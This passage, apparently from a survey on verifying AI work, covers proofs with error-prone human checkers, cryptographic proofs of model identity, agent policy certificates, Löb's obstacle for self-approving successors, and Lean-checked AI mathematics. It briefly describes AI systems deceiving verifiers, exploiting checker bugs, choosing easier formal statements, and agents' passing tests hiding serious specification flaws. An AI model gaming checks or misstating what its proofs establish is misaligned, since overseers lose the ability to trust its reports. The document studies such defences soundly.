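The verifier checks that 3 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any common divisor of 15 and 21 must also divide the right-hand side, which equals 3, so no common divisor is larger than 3.

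The two guarantees differ in strength. No model, even a deceptive one, can make the verifier accept a wrong answer except with small probability. But the guarantee that the model can prove its correct answers holds only on average over some range of inputs, so the model may fail on unfamiliar ones. The user then gets no verified answer, which is much safer than accepting a false one. The method also requires a verification procedure that people have already designed for the problem, and most questions people ask chatbots have none.

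### Verifiers who make mistakes

Classical interactive proofs assume that the verifier never miscalculates. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption and consider a person who questions a language model and sometimes makes a mistake in a check. In their protocol, the person accepts the claim after enough checks pass and rejects it as soon as one fails.

When the checker can make mistakes, extra checks can lead to more correct answers being rejected. Suppose a person performs Freivalds' check by hand and, in 1% of the rounds with a correct product, finds a discrepancy that isn't there. If they make no other kind of mistake, five rounds accept a wrong product at most about 3% of the time and a correct one 95% of the time. With 20 rounds, the risk of accepting a wrong product falls below one in a million, but the person rejects almost a fifth of the correct ones.

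Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on false acceptances that holds whatever the model outputs, even if the person's next question depends on its earlier answers. Applying the result requires two numbers: how often a check can pass when the claim is false, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. The first is easy to find for tasks with a known structure. For example, if a conference schedule breaks at least one of its 50 requirements, a correct check of one requirement chosen at random passes at most 98% of the time. Nobody knows the corresponding number for a legal argument or a medical recommendation.

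The study relied entirely on simulations, in which a second language model, rather than a person, verified answers to difficult exam questions. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. Earlier experiments with people give reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 study by William Saunders and co-authors in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' opinions of individual steps varied widely, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

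### Proving which model produced an output

Cryptographers have made rapid progress on a different task, proving that a particular model produced a particular output. Customers of a commercial AI service can't tell whether the company used the model they paid for or a cheaper one. To let them check, the company can publish a *commitment* to its model, a short code that fixes the model's parameters, and then attach a proof to each answer.

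*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses the sum-check protocol for such proofs. It generates the verifier's random numbers by applying a hash function to the messages sent so far, so the prover can produce the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later. This makes the guarantee depend on cryptographic assumptions about the hash function.

Anthropic released a similar system, FlashProve, in November 2026. The table compares the two, using figures from Solberg and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

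| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) |
| Tokens in the proof | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| GPU time compared with ordinary use | about 90 times | about 72 to 94 times |
| Size of proof | 135 MiB | 19 MB |
| Time to check | 19 seconds on one processor core | 21 seconds on one thread |
| Hides the model's parameters | no | yes |

Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove its 4,096 tokens on one GPU, which costs about 6.4 cents. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the output with Solberg's own software, which runs the model more slowly than a standard program would. This is expensive for everyday chats but affordable for an occasional audit, and proving times have fallen quickly. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic, that an earlier system,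 VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model.

Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so the proofs don't cover the model that companies normally run. Models usually calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is handling. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the whole-number version and the original agreed on the most likely next token in 86.3% of positions. A company would have to serve the whole-number version for the proof to apply to its actual answers.

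FlashProve's guarantees are also limited. Solberg notes that a proof checks a single token by default, although an optional mode checks every token in a reply by a looser standard. Anthropic used the proof assistant Lean to verify the protocol, but according to Help Net Security, the company doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

Faster methods check only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the verifier starts at a random output of the network and recomputes it from the values that feed into it. The verifier then picks one of those values at random, checks it the same way, and continues back to the input. The method reduces the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. It is designed to detect a substitute model that behaves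 very differently, and does not guarantee that every step was correct.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also uses random checks, so companies can keep running their models with ordinary rounding. At the default settings, however, a company could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass the checks.

### Proving that the output is right

Even a perfect proof of this kind does not show that the answer is true. It could establish beyond reasonable doubt that Qwen2.5-32B produced the sentence "98 is not the sum of two primes", but the certificate 98 = 19 + 79 shows that the sentence is false, whichever model wrote it. Song explicitly excludes the truth of information that a model receives from external tools. If a search engine returns a false claim and the model repeats it, the proof is still valid.

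Knowing which model produced an answer is useful for other purposes. For example, an outside evaluator can use the proof to confirm that the public is using the model it tested. The evaluator's evidence about the tested model, including its error rate, then applies to the public one.

In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes applying the same cryptographic tools to an AI agent's actions. People write a policy in formal logic, and software translates it into equations between polynomials. The agent must attach a proof that its proposed action satisfies these equations. A verifier checks the proof before the action takes place, which is essential if the action can't be undone. The verifier doesn't have to trust the agent or repeat its work.

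For example, a policy for a travel agent might require a flight on 5 June that costs no more than £300. A valid certificate would rule out a flight on the wrong day or at a higher price. But if the policy didn't mention the destination, a £200 flight to the wrong city could still get a valid certificate. Gabbay acknowledges that a certificate cannot show that the specification is the right one.

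## What a weaker proof system can establish about a stronger one

A formal proof has the same kind of limit as a policy certificate, because it shows that a theorem follows from its axioms but not that the axioms are true. This matters when a powerful system proves theorems from strong axioms, such as ZF, and the people checking its proofs trust only weaker ones, such as PA.

### Valid proofs of false theorems

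A proof is *valid* if every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A checker can confirm this line by line, and the work usually grows only modestly with the length of the proof. Checking a proof in ZF doesn't require believing in ZF, because the checker only compares texts.

A valid proof can have a false conclusion. Suppose we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA and call the result PA\*. If PA is consistent, so is PA\*, because a contradiction in PA\* would give a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. PA\* can prove that a program that searches PA for a proof of 0 = 1 will halt. Every correct checker will accept this proof, even though the program runs forever if PA is consistent.

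Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, discuss a similar gap in the case for trusting the proof assistant Lean. Earlier work had shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC is consistent with the existence of infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals* (infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove there are any). Consistency isn't enough to make Lean's theorems believable, since ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is also consistent if ZFC is. Bresolin and Mamino therefore proved that Lean's logic and ZFC with these cardinals prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. So a mathematician who accepts the axioms of ZFC with these cardinals as true should also accept a valid Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture.

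It isn't always obvious how strong the axioms behind a proof are. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, but the list leaves out Lean's built-in rules, which provide much of its strength. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* suggests that the list would be empty for a fully constructive proof of PA's consistency.

### How much trust each kind of claim needs

Suppose a strong system S proves that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. This is an existence claim, so we can ask for the number and test it. If the test confirms that the number is not such a sum, the claim is true whether or not S's axioms are. But a proof doesn't always provide an example, and some examples are too large to test. We then have to trust that S proves no false existence claims. Consistency doesn't guarantee this, since PA\* is consistent and still proves a false existence claim.

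If S instead proves Goldbach's conjecture, a never claim, there is no example to test. But we can trust the result as long as we know that S is consistent. If there were a counterexample, S could also prove that by writing out the calculation, so S would be inconsistent. Even PA\* is reliable about never claims, provided that PA is consistent.

The twin prime conjecture states that for every number n there is a larger pair of twin primes. A proof in S guarantees that a claim of this form is true if S proves no false existence claims, but the consistency of S alone isn't enough. From a proof of the conjecture, S could derive that there is a pair above 1,000, a pair above a million, and so on. These are all existence claims, so they would all be true, and therefore so would the conjecture.

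Given a proof of Goldbach's conjecture in ZF, PA can prove that the conjecture is true if ZF is consistent. But PA cannot prove that ZF is consistent. If it could, ZF could too, because ZF can reproduce any proof in PA, and no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Hilbert's programme

In the early 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert set out to justify strong mathematics using weaker methods. Zach recounts in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* that critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer objected to proofs that treat infinite collections as if they were complete. Hilbert proposed to write all of mathematics as a formal system and then prove it consistent using only *finitary* reasoning, which deals with concrete signs such as rows of strokes. He never defined finitary reasoning precisely, but a widely accepted view equates it with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA).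 PRA is weaker than PA, and we can compute its functions using loops that run for a number of rounds fixed in advance.

Hilbert's group tried to show that they could remove the infinite reasoning from any supposed proof of 0 = 1. In the simplest case, the proof uses a single term that means "a number with property A, if there is one", along with axioms stating that if some number t has property A, then so does the number the term stands for. We replace the term with 0 everywhere, which leaves only statements that we can check by calculation. An axiom is then false only if some t in the proof has property A and 0 doesn't. In that case, we use t instead of 0, which makes all the axioms true. Since the proof's rules lead only from truths to truths, it can't end in 0 = 1.

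This gets very complicated when such terms contain each other, and Wilhelm Ackermann's 1924 proof for a stronger system contained an error. But if the plan had worked, every "never" claim that mathematicians proved by infinite methods would have been true, by the argument we used for Goldbach's conjecture. Hilbert gave a version of that argument in 1928.

Gödel's second theorem ended the original plan. Gödel at first thought that some finitary methods might fall outside the systems he had studied. But Zach reports that since about 1934 almost everyone has accepted that all the finitary methods of the time can be carried out in PA. Those methods therefore can't prove that PA is consistent, let alone ZF.

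Part of Hilbert's plan survived as conservation results. A strong system is *conservative* over a weaker one for some kind of claim if the weaker system can prove every claim of that kind that the strong one can. For example, the system WKL₀ has axioms about infinite sets and can prove important theorems of analysis, such as the Hahn–Banach theorem. Yet whenever it proves that for every number x there is a number y with some checkable property, PRA can prove the same claim. The proof of this fact is finitary, so even a strict follower of Hilbert can use WKL₀ to establish such claims.

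These conservation results cover a large amount of mathematics. According to Sieg's *Proof theory* (1998), most of classical analysis fits into systems that are conservative over arithmetic or parts of it. The results can't cover everything, because ZF can prove that PA never derives a contradiction and PA can't.

### When translation makes proofs longer

A conservation result often comes with a procedure that turns any proof in the strong system into one in the weaker system, but the new proof can be enormous. For example, IΣ₁ adds only a little induction to PRA, yet some of its proofs are super-exponentially shorter. If n is the length of such a proof in IΣ₁, the length of the PRA proof eventually outgrows 2ⁿ, 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and every other tower of exponents of fixed height.

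In 1936 Gödel announced that the difference in proof length can be larger still. If a system S includes a system W and proves a claim that W cannot, then for theorems that both prove, no computable function limits how much longer W's proofs can be than S's.

Suppose there were such a function f. Whenever both systems prove a theorem and S has a proof of n symbols, W would have one of at most f(n) symbols. For any statement B, S has a short proof of "C or B", which adds one step to its proof of C. If that proof has n symbols, we could find out whether W proves "C or B" by checking every text of up to f(n) symbols. W proves "C or B" exactly when W\*, the system formed by adding the axiom "C is false" to W, proves B. A program could therefore decide, for every statement, whether W\* proves it.

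No such program can exist. If it did, we could write a program D that uses it to check whether W\* proves "D outputs 1". D outputs 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. If D outputs 0, W\* can also prove that D outputs 0, by writing out the finished run, so W\* is inconsistent. But W\* is consistent, because W cannot prove C. If D outputs 1, W\* can prove that in the same way, so D should have output 0.

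### Goodstein's theorem

A theorem that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 shows what a stronger system can add. We write a number using powers of 2, with the exponents also written this way, then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. We write the result using powers of 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on. If we start with 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. If we start with 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109 and keeps growing for a very long time. The theorem states that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number, although from 4 this takes about 7 × 10¹²¹²¹⁰⁶⁹⁴ steps.

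The proof replaces the base with ω, which is larger than every whole number. The results are *ordinals*, which continue the order of the whole numbers past infinity.

| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 4²·2 + 4·2 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 5²·2 + 5·2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
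| 6 | 83 | 6²·2 + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

Changing the base doesn't affect the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it, so the ordinals in the last column keep falling even while the numbers grow. No sequence of ordinals can fall forever, so the numbers must eventually reach 0. The ordinals work like the ranking functions that termination provers look for, but with ordinals instead of whole numbers.

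ZF can carry out this proof, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. The ordinals needed for different starting numbers lie below ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) or a taller tower of ω's. For each particular tower, PA can prove that no sequence starting below it decreases forever, but it cannot prove this for all the towers at once. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1936 that this general principle, added to finitary reasoning, proves that PA is consistent. Goodstein's theorem also implies that PA is consistent, which is why PA cannot prove it.

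Someone who trusts only PA can confirm that ZF's proof of Goodstein's theorem is valid. But the theorem states that for every starting number there is a step at which the sequence reaches 0, so believing it because of that proof requires trusting that ZF proves no false existence claims. For any single starting number, PA can prove that the sequence reaches 0, and the proof doesn't have to write out the whole run because it can use the ordinals below the relevant tower of ω's.

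PRA can also prove that the sequence reaches 0 from any particular start, since a finished run is a proof. But the length of a PRA proof limits how long a run it can establish. The sequence starting from 16, which corresponds to ω^(ω^ω), runs for so long that every PRA proof that it reaches 0 is far too long for anyone to write down. PA has a proof of manageable length.

### Löb's theorem

It would save a lot of work if a system could skip such proofs. A conservation result might tell us that PRA has a proof of some claim A, without anyone having written it out. We would like PRA to be able to conclude that A is true simply because it has a proof. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that a system can draw this conclusion in advance only where it is useless:

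*If F proves "if F proves A, then A is true", then F proves A.*

Let F be any system strong enough for the second incompleteness theorem, and suppose it proves "if F proves A, then A is true". Let F\* be F plus the axiom "A is false". Then F\* proves that F does not prove A. Proving this amounts to proving that F\* is consistent, because F proves A exactly when adding "A is false" leads to a contradiction. So F\* proves its own consistency, and by the second incompleteness theorem it must be inconsistent. Therefore F proves A.

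Suppose a mathematician proved in ZF that if ZF proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true. By Löb's theorem, ZF would then prove the conjecture. If a system could prove, for every claim, that the claim is true if the system proves it, it could do so for 0 = 1. By the same theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1.

A weaker system can't prove that everything a stronger one proves about whole numbers is true. If PA could prove this about ZF, it could also prove it about itself, because ZF proves everything PA does. PA would then be inconsistent.

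F can still use any theorem it has proved. We can also add the axiom "whatever F proves is true", but this creates a new system, and the axiom doesn't cover everything that system proves.

### Agents that approve their successors

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI systems that build their own successors. On LessWrong, an agent is called *tiling* if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. The first agent needs some reason to trust that the later ones will keep its goals.

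Suppose a warehouse robot may act only after proving in PA that the action won't start a fire, and it could build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The first robot can prove that its successor will act only if PA proves the action safe. To approve the successor, it must also prove that an action is safe whenever PA proves it safe. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this about a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. The first robot would therefore have to prove the safety of every action its successor might take, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can find better plans. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the *Löbian obstacle*.

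One way around this obstacle is for each successor to use a weaker proof system than its predecessor. Let PA₁ be PA plus "whatever PA proves is true", and let PA₂ be PA₁ plus "whatever PA₁ proves is true". A robot that uses PA₂ can approve one that uses PA₁, which can approve one that uses PA. But the robot that uses PA can't approve another that uses PA, and we would expect better robots to reason at least as well as their predecessors.

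Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered adding an unspecified number κ to the language. If a successor proves a claim that mentions κ, its predecessor may conclude the same claim with κ − 1 in place of κ. Every generation can then use the same system, but trust still decreases with each step, and the goal must make sense with κ in it. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a related mechanism for *higher-order logic* (HOL), the logic of several proof assistants. It allows limited reasoning from "HOL proves this" to "this is true", but requires an assumption much like the existence of an inaccessible cardinal.

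Probabilities offer another way for a system to trust itself without Löb's contradiction. Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that a market that meets their logical induction criterion eventually sets prices in line with its own future ones. Roughly, conditional on tomorrow's price for a claim being above 90 cents, today's price should be at least about 90 cents. Like their other results, this holds only in the long run.

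The obstacle limits what the robot can prove about its successor, but not what its designers can prove about both robots. Designers who accept ZF can prove that PA proves only truths about whole numbers, and so conclude that both robots are safe if the robots' description of the warehouse is correct. The first robot could also approve a successor for a simpler reason, such as a fuse that cuts the power before anything gets hot enough to burn. This requires a proof about the fuse, but no general trust in the successor's reasoning.

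Current self-improving systems don't use such proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier methods favoured versions with high scores on programming benchmarks, but these scores poorly predicted which versions would produce good successors. Wang and colleagues therefore judge a version by how well its descendants do. Löb's theorem doesn't limit this kind of selection, but good scores, even those of descendants, don't guarantee that later versions will be safe.

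### HOL Light checks itself

Verifying a proof assistant raises the same problem of self-trust. HOL Light's kernel is only about 400 lines long, but a bug in it could let the system accept a false theorem. John Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* mentions an announcement that a theorem prover had solved an open problem. People later traced the supposed solution to a bug in the prover.

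Harrison decided to verify HOL Light using HOL Light itself. The second incompleteness theorem meant that he couldn't prove HOL consistent in HOL, so he proved two nearby results:

- HOL proves that HOL *without* its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL *with* an extra axiom proves that HOL is consistent.

The axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many basic objects. Without it, we can assume there is only one. Each collection that HOL then builds, such as the functions or the functions of functions, is finite, and all of them fit inside one infinite set. With the axiom, we need room for the whole numbers, the set of all sets of whole numbers, the set of all sets of those, and so on. HOL can't prove that any set is large enough for all of them, so Harrison added an axiom that provides one. ZF can prove that such a set exists, so the new axiom isn't controversial.

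Neither result is the one we would most like, but both are useful. Almost all the bugs in versions of HOL had involved renaming variables, and such bugs cause contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. For example, a function might take a true-or-false value called x, ignore it, and return another object, also called x, whose type is left open. If we set that type to true-or-false as well and forget to rename one of the variables, the function returns its input instead. A proof that covers the renaming code rules out this kind of mistake.

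A bug in HOL Light could have produced a false proof that HOL Light has no such bugs. Harrison thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would affect this proof. Isabelle, a proof assistant with a similar logic but very different code, can also recheck the proof. A larger gap was that Harrison verified a detailed model of the kernel instead of its code, and left out the rules for introducing definitions. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues later added these rules and produced a verified implementation in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*.

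### Milawa's chain of checkers

*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes a theorem prover that starts with a simple checker and uses it to justify more powerful ones. The first checker accepts only proofs that spell out every basic step. To turn "A or B" into "B or A", for example, a proof must introduce "not A or A" and combine the two statements. The second checker accepts this swap as a single step, along with 25 other shortcuts. The last of the eleven checkers can accept a whole sequence of automatic proof methods as one step.

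Before Milawa switches to a new checker, the current one must accept a proof of a *fidelity claim*. The claim is that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, Milawa's first checker would also accept some proof of that formula. Davis and Myreen measured how much switching checkers shortened one proof about part of Milawa.

| Checker | Size of proof (million pairs of data) | Time to check |
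|---|---|---|
| 1 | too large to build with 25 GB of memory | – |
| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 4 | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | 2.7 minutes |

These savings differ from those in Gödel's speed-up theorem, because all eleven checkers can prove the same theorems. A program can expand each shortcut into basic steps, so there is a computable limit on how much longer the full proof can be.

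Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a fidelity claim is about which formulas have proofs, not which are true. The Milawa project page calls the later checkers sound in the sense that they accept only formulas that the first one could. But the method still requires some trust in the logic. Each time a new checker accepts a proof, the fidelity claim implies that a fully detailed proof exists, though usually nobody writes it out. It isn't enough for Milawa's logic to be consistent, because a consistent logic like PA\* might prove that a detailed proof exists when there is none.

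Davis and Myreen closed this gap using HOL4, another proof assistant. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 1,700-line kernel follows the logic, and that the software running the kernel executes it correctly, down to the machine code. They still had to assume that the processor works and that a few hundred lines of unverified code are right. They also had to trust HOL4, whose logic is stronger than Milawa's.

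## Checking proofs written by AI systems

AI systems now write proofs that software can check step by step. People can find out whether such a proof is valid without understanding it or trusting the system that wrote it, but someone still has to make sure that it proves the right statement.

### From a prompt to an accepted proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tried this with the small theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a version that Lean would accept without errors. The factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a proof that Lean accepted.

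With Lean's main library, mathlib, a proof of this kind takes five lines:

```lean
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The first two lines state the theorem, named p_nonneg, which says that the expression is at least 0 for every real number x that is at least −1. The remaining lines prove it. The third line states the factorisation, which the command `ring` proves by expanding both sides, and the fourth substitutes it into the claim. The last line uses the fact that a product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. One factor is a square, so it is never negative, and the other is x + 1, for which `linarith` derives 0 ≤ x + 1 from the assumption hx.

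Commands such as `ring` and `linarith` are *tactics*, programs that look for a proof and write it out in much greater detail. The kernel then goes through the detailed proof, determines which statement it proves, and compares this with the statement in the first two lines. If a bug in `ring` produced an invalid step, the kernel would reject it. If the factorisation were wrong, `ring` would find no proof.

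The final step is to check which axioms the proof uses. The command `#print axioms p_nonneg` lists three axioms, which most mathematics in Lean relies on. If a file has `sorry` in place of a missing proof, Lean still processes it, but gives a warning and adds an extra axiom, `sorryAx`, to the list. Rocq has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`.

### Why the author doesn't matter to the kernel

Whether the kernel accepts a proof depends only on the statement, the proof and the axioms. A valid proof therefore establishes the same thing whether it comes from an honest mathematician or from an AI system that guessed at random or is trying to deceive its users. Debate, by contrast, depends on one of the systems arguing for the truth.

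Developers can therefore use a system that usually fails. If it makes a thousand attempts and one is valid, the kernel rejects the other 999 and nobody has to read them.

The system's abilities and motives still matter outside the kernel's rules. A more capable system can prove more theorems. If the kernel has a bug, a system trained to get proofs accepted is more likely to find it than a person just trying to prove a theorem. If the system also writes the formal statement, it may choose one that is easier to prove.

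### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level math problems (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

By August, OpenAI was publishing Lean proofs alongside its manuscripts. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on ten long-standing open problems. An early version of GPT-6 Astra found the arguments, using about $2,000 of computation at OpenAI's prices. People then worked with the model to write them up, and the model translated each argument into Lean. The manuscript is 249 pages long, according to Quartz (2026). But someone who only wants to know what the Lean proofs establish can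 read twelve formal statements instead, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that an unreleased model took about 88 hours to find the solution. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

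On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and hasn't said which ones the model failed to solve. At release, 127 of the 372 solutions, or about a third, came with a formal proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to repository figures reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

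OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that some results without formal proofs could have errors. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company promised to fix errors quickly and will keep earlier versions public.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) points out that all three came from a group without Lean proofs. That is weak evidence that the results with Lean proofs are more reliable, because it was a single error and about two thirds of the problems had no Lean proof. A better reason to trust the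 formally proved results is that Lean's kernel checked every step.

Three withdrawals out of 722 do not establish an error rate, because outside mathematicians have examined only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

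Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The same article reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, labelled one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". But the model could have rejected a correct proof. A Lean proof is most useful when neither experts nor other AI systems can reliably judge whether a result is correct.

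OpenAI announced further results on 26 October, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it. They want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. A Lean proof could settle whether the argument is valid, but experts would still have to check that the formal statement captures what it means for the theory to exist.

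Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics, and that several start-ups, including Harmonic, Axiom Math and Math Inc., specialise in it. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, describes what they call the first large-scale test of whether AI systems can solve open problems by writing formal proofs. Amateurs use such tools too, as with the Rocq proof for the 215-state machine.

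### Programs that come with proofs

*Vericoding* means having an AI system write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. A specification for sorting, for example, might require the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

The table below gives results from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for programs written in Rust.

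| Task | Tool | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore missing hints in a proof (DafnyBench) | Dafny | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| Write a program that meets a specification | Dafny | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| Write a program that meets a specification | Verus | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Solve programming problems with formal requirements (FVAPPS) | Lean | 38.0% | 41.8% |

The tasks differ, so these percentages are not a ranking of the tools. Dafny also finds much of a proof automatically, while in Lean the author usually has to write more of it. The models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

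People can achieve the success rate in the last column by giving each task to every model and keeping whichever answer the verifier accepts. They don't need to know in advance which model to trust.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that the best result in the original DafnyBench study was about 68%, so the rise to 89% is real progress on the same tasks. But DafnyBench provides the program and its specification, and the model only has to add hints, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can write a good specification or find proofs for a large body of existing code.

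### Verified checkers for solvers

Dafny and Verus rely on a *solver*, a large program called z3, rather than on a small kernel like Lean's. Verus translates a program and its specification into logical formulas that can be satisfied only if the program can violate the specification, then passes them to z3. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every formula, Verus accepts the program.

A solver that answers "satisfiable" can supply an example, but "unsatisfiable" needs a different kind of certificate, made up of small steps. In the earlier party problem, at least one of Ada and Ben must come, they must not both come, and each comes if the other does. Two steps show that no guest list obeys all four rules:

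1. Ada comes. If she stayed away, Ben would have to come, and then she would have to come too.
2. This is a contradiction. Since Ada comes, Ben must come, but they must not both come.

In a common format called LRAT, each step also names the rules it uses, in order. The checker doesn't have to search for them, so it can be a small program, though the certificates can still be huge.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp 2026) describes a project in which AI agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, built checkers for such certificates. The agents wrote all the code and proofs. People reviewed only the specifications, and software was supposed to stop the agents from changing a specification after its review. For most types of certificate, the agents built two checkers. They generated a slow one from definitions in the proof assistant Isabelle, where they had proved it sound, and wrote a fast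 one in Rust, which they verified with Verus.

Verifying the fast checkers with Verus meant relying on z3, one of the solvers the project set out not to trust. The agents therefore modified z3 to output a certificate with each answer, and ran the new checkers on its answers about the checkers' own code. This isn't circular, because the project also checked every certificate with a checker that doesn't depend on Verus.

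The checkers certified all 3,726 queries that Verus sent to z3 for 20 Rust packages. Certification took about as long as the original verification. For another solver, clingo, both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of 15,693 runs. The perfect score on the Rust packages is weak evidence of how the checkers would do on ordinary software, because three of the packages were the checkers themselves and the other seventeen were examples from Philipp's earlier tutorial or tests that an agent had written. Philipp says the results show that the format covers the code it was built for.

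People still had to trust the Isabelle kernel, the compilers, the programs that read the input files, the specifications, and the first part of Verus's translation. Philipp knows of three translation bugs in that version of Verus that let it verify a false claim about an ordinary program. In these cases z3's answer is correct and the certificate is valid, but the formula doesn't express the claim the programmer wanted to check.

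The project also shows that an agent's own tests may be weak evidence that its work is correct. Four of six reviews of the rules for checking part of Verus's translation found serious problems, although the agents' tests had passed every time. One reviewer constructed a false proof that the system reported as fully certified. All the agents came from one family of models, so the author and the reviewer of a specification may well miss the same errors.

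### Bugs in checkers

A checker with a bug can accept an invalid proof. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found, on average, one critical bug a year in Rocq. Someone proving an ordinary theorem is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident.

Philipp found bugs in three widely used certificate checkers, each of which accepted a "proof" that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable. One of the checkers, drat-trim, treats a number that starts with 0 as octal, so it reads 010 as 8. Suppose a formula requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, and the file writes the second requirement as −010. The checker then reads the formula as requiring variable 8 to be both true and false, and accepts a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable.

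A second, independently written checker makes such errors much less likely to go unnoticed, because both checkers would have to accept a false proof. For example, Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean, a separate checker for Lean, can recheck all of mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original kernel. Another approach is to verify the kernel, as Harrison did for HOL Light.

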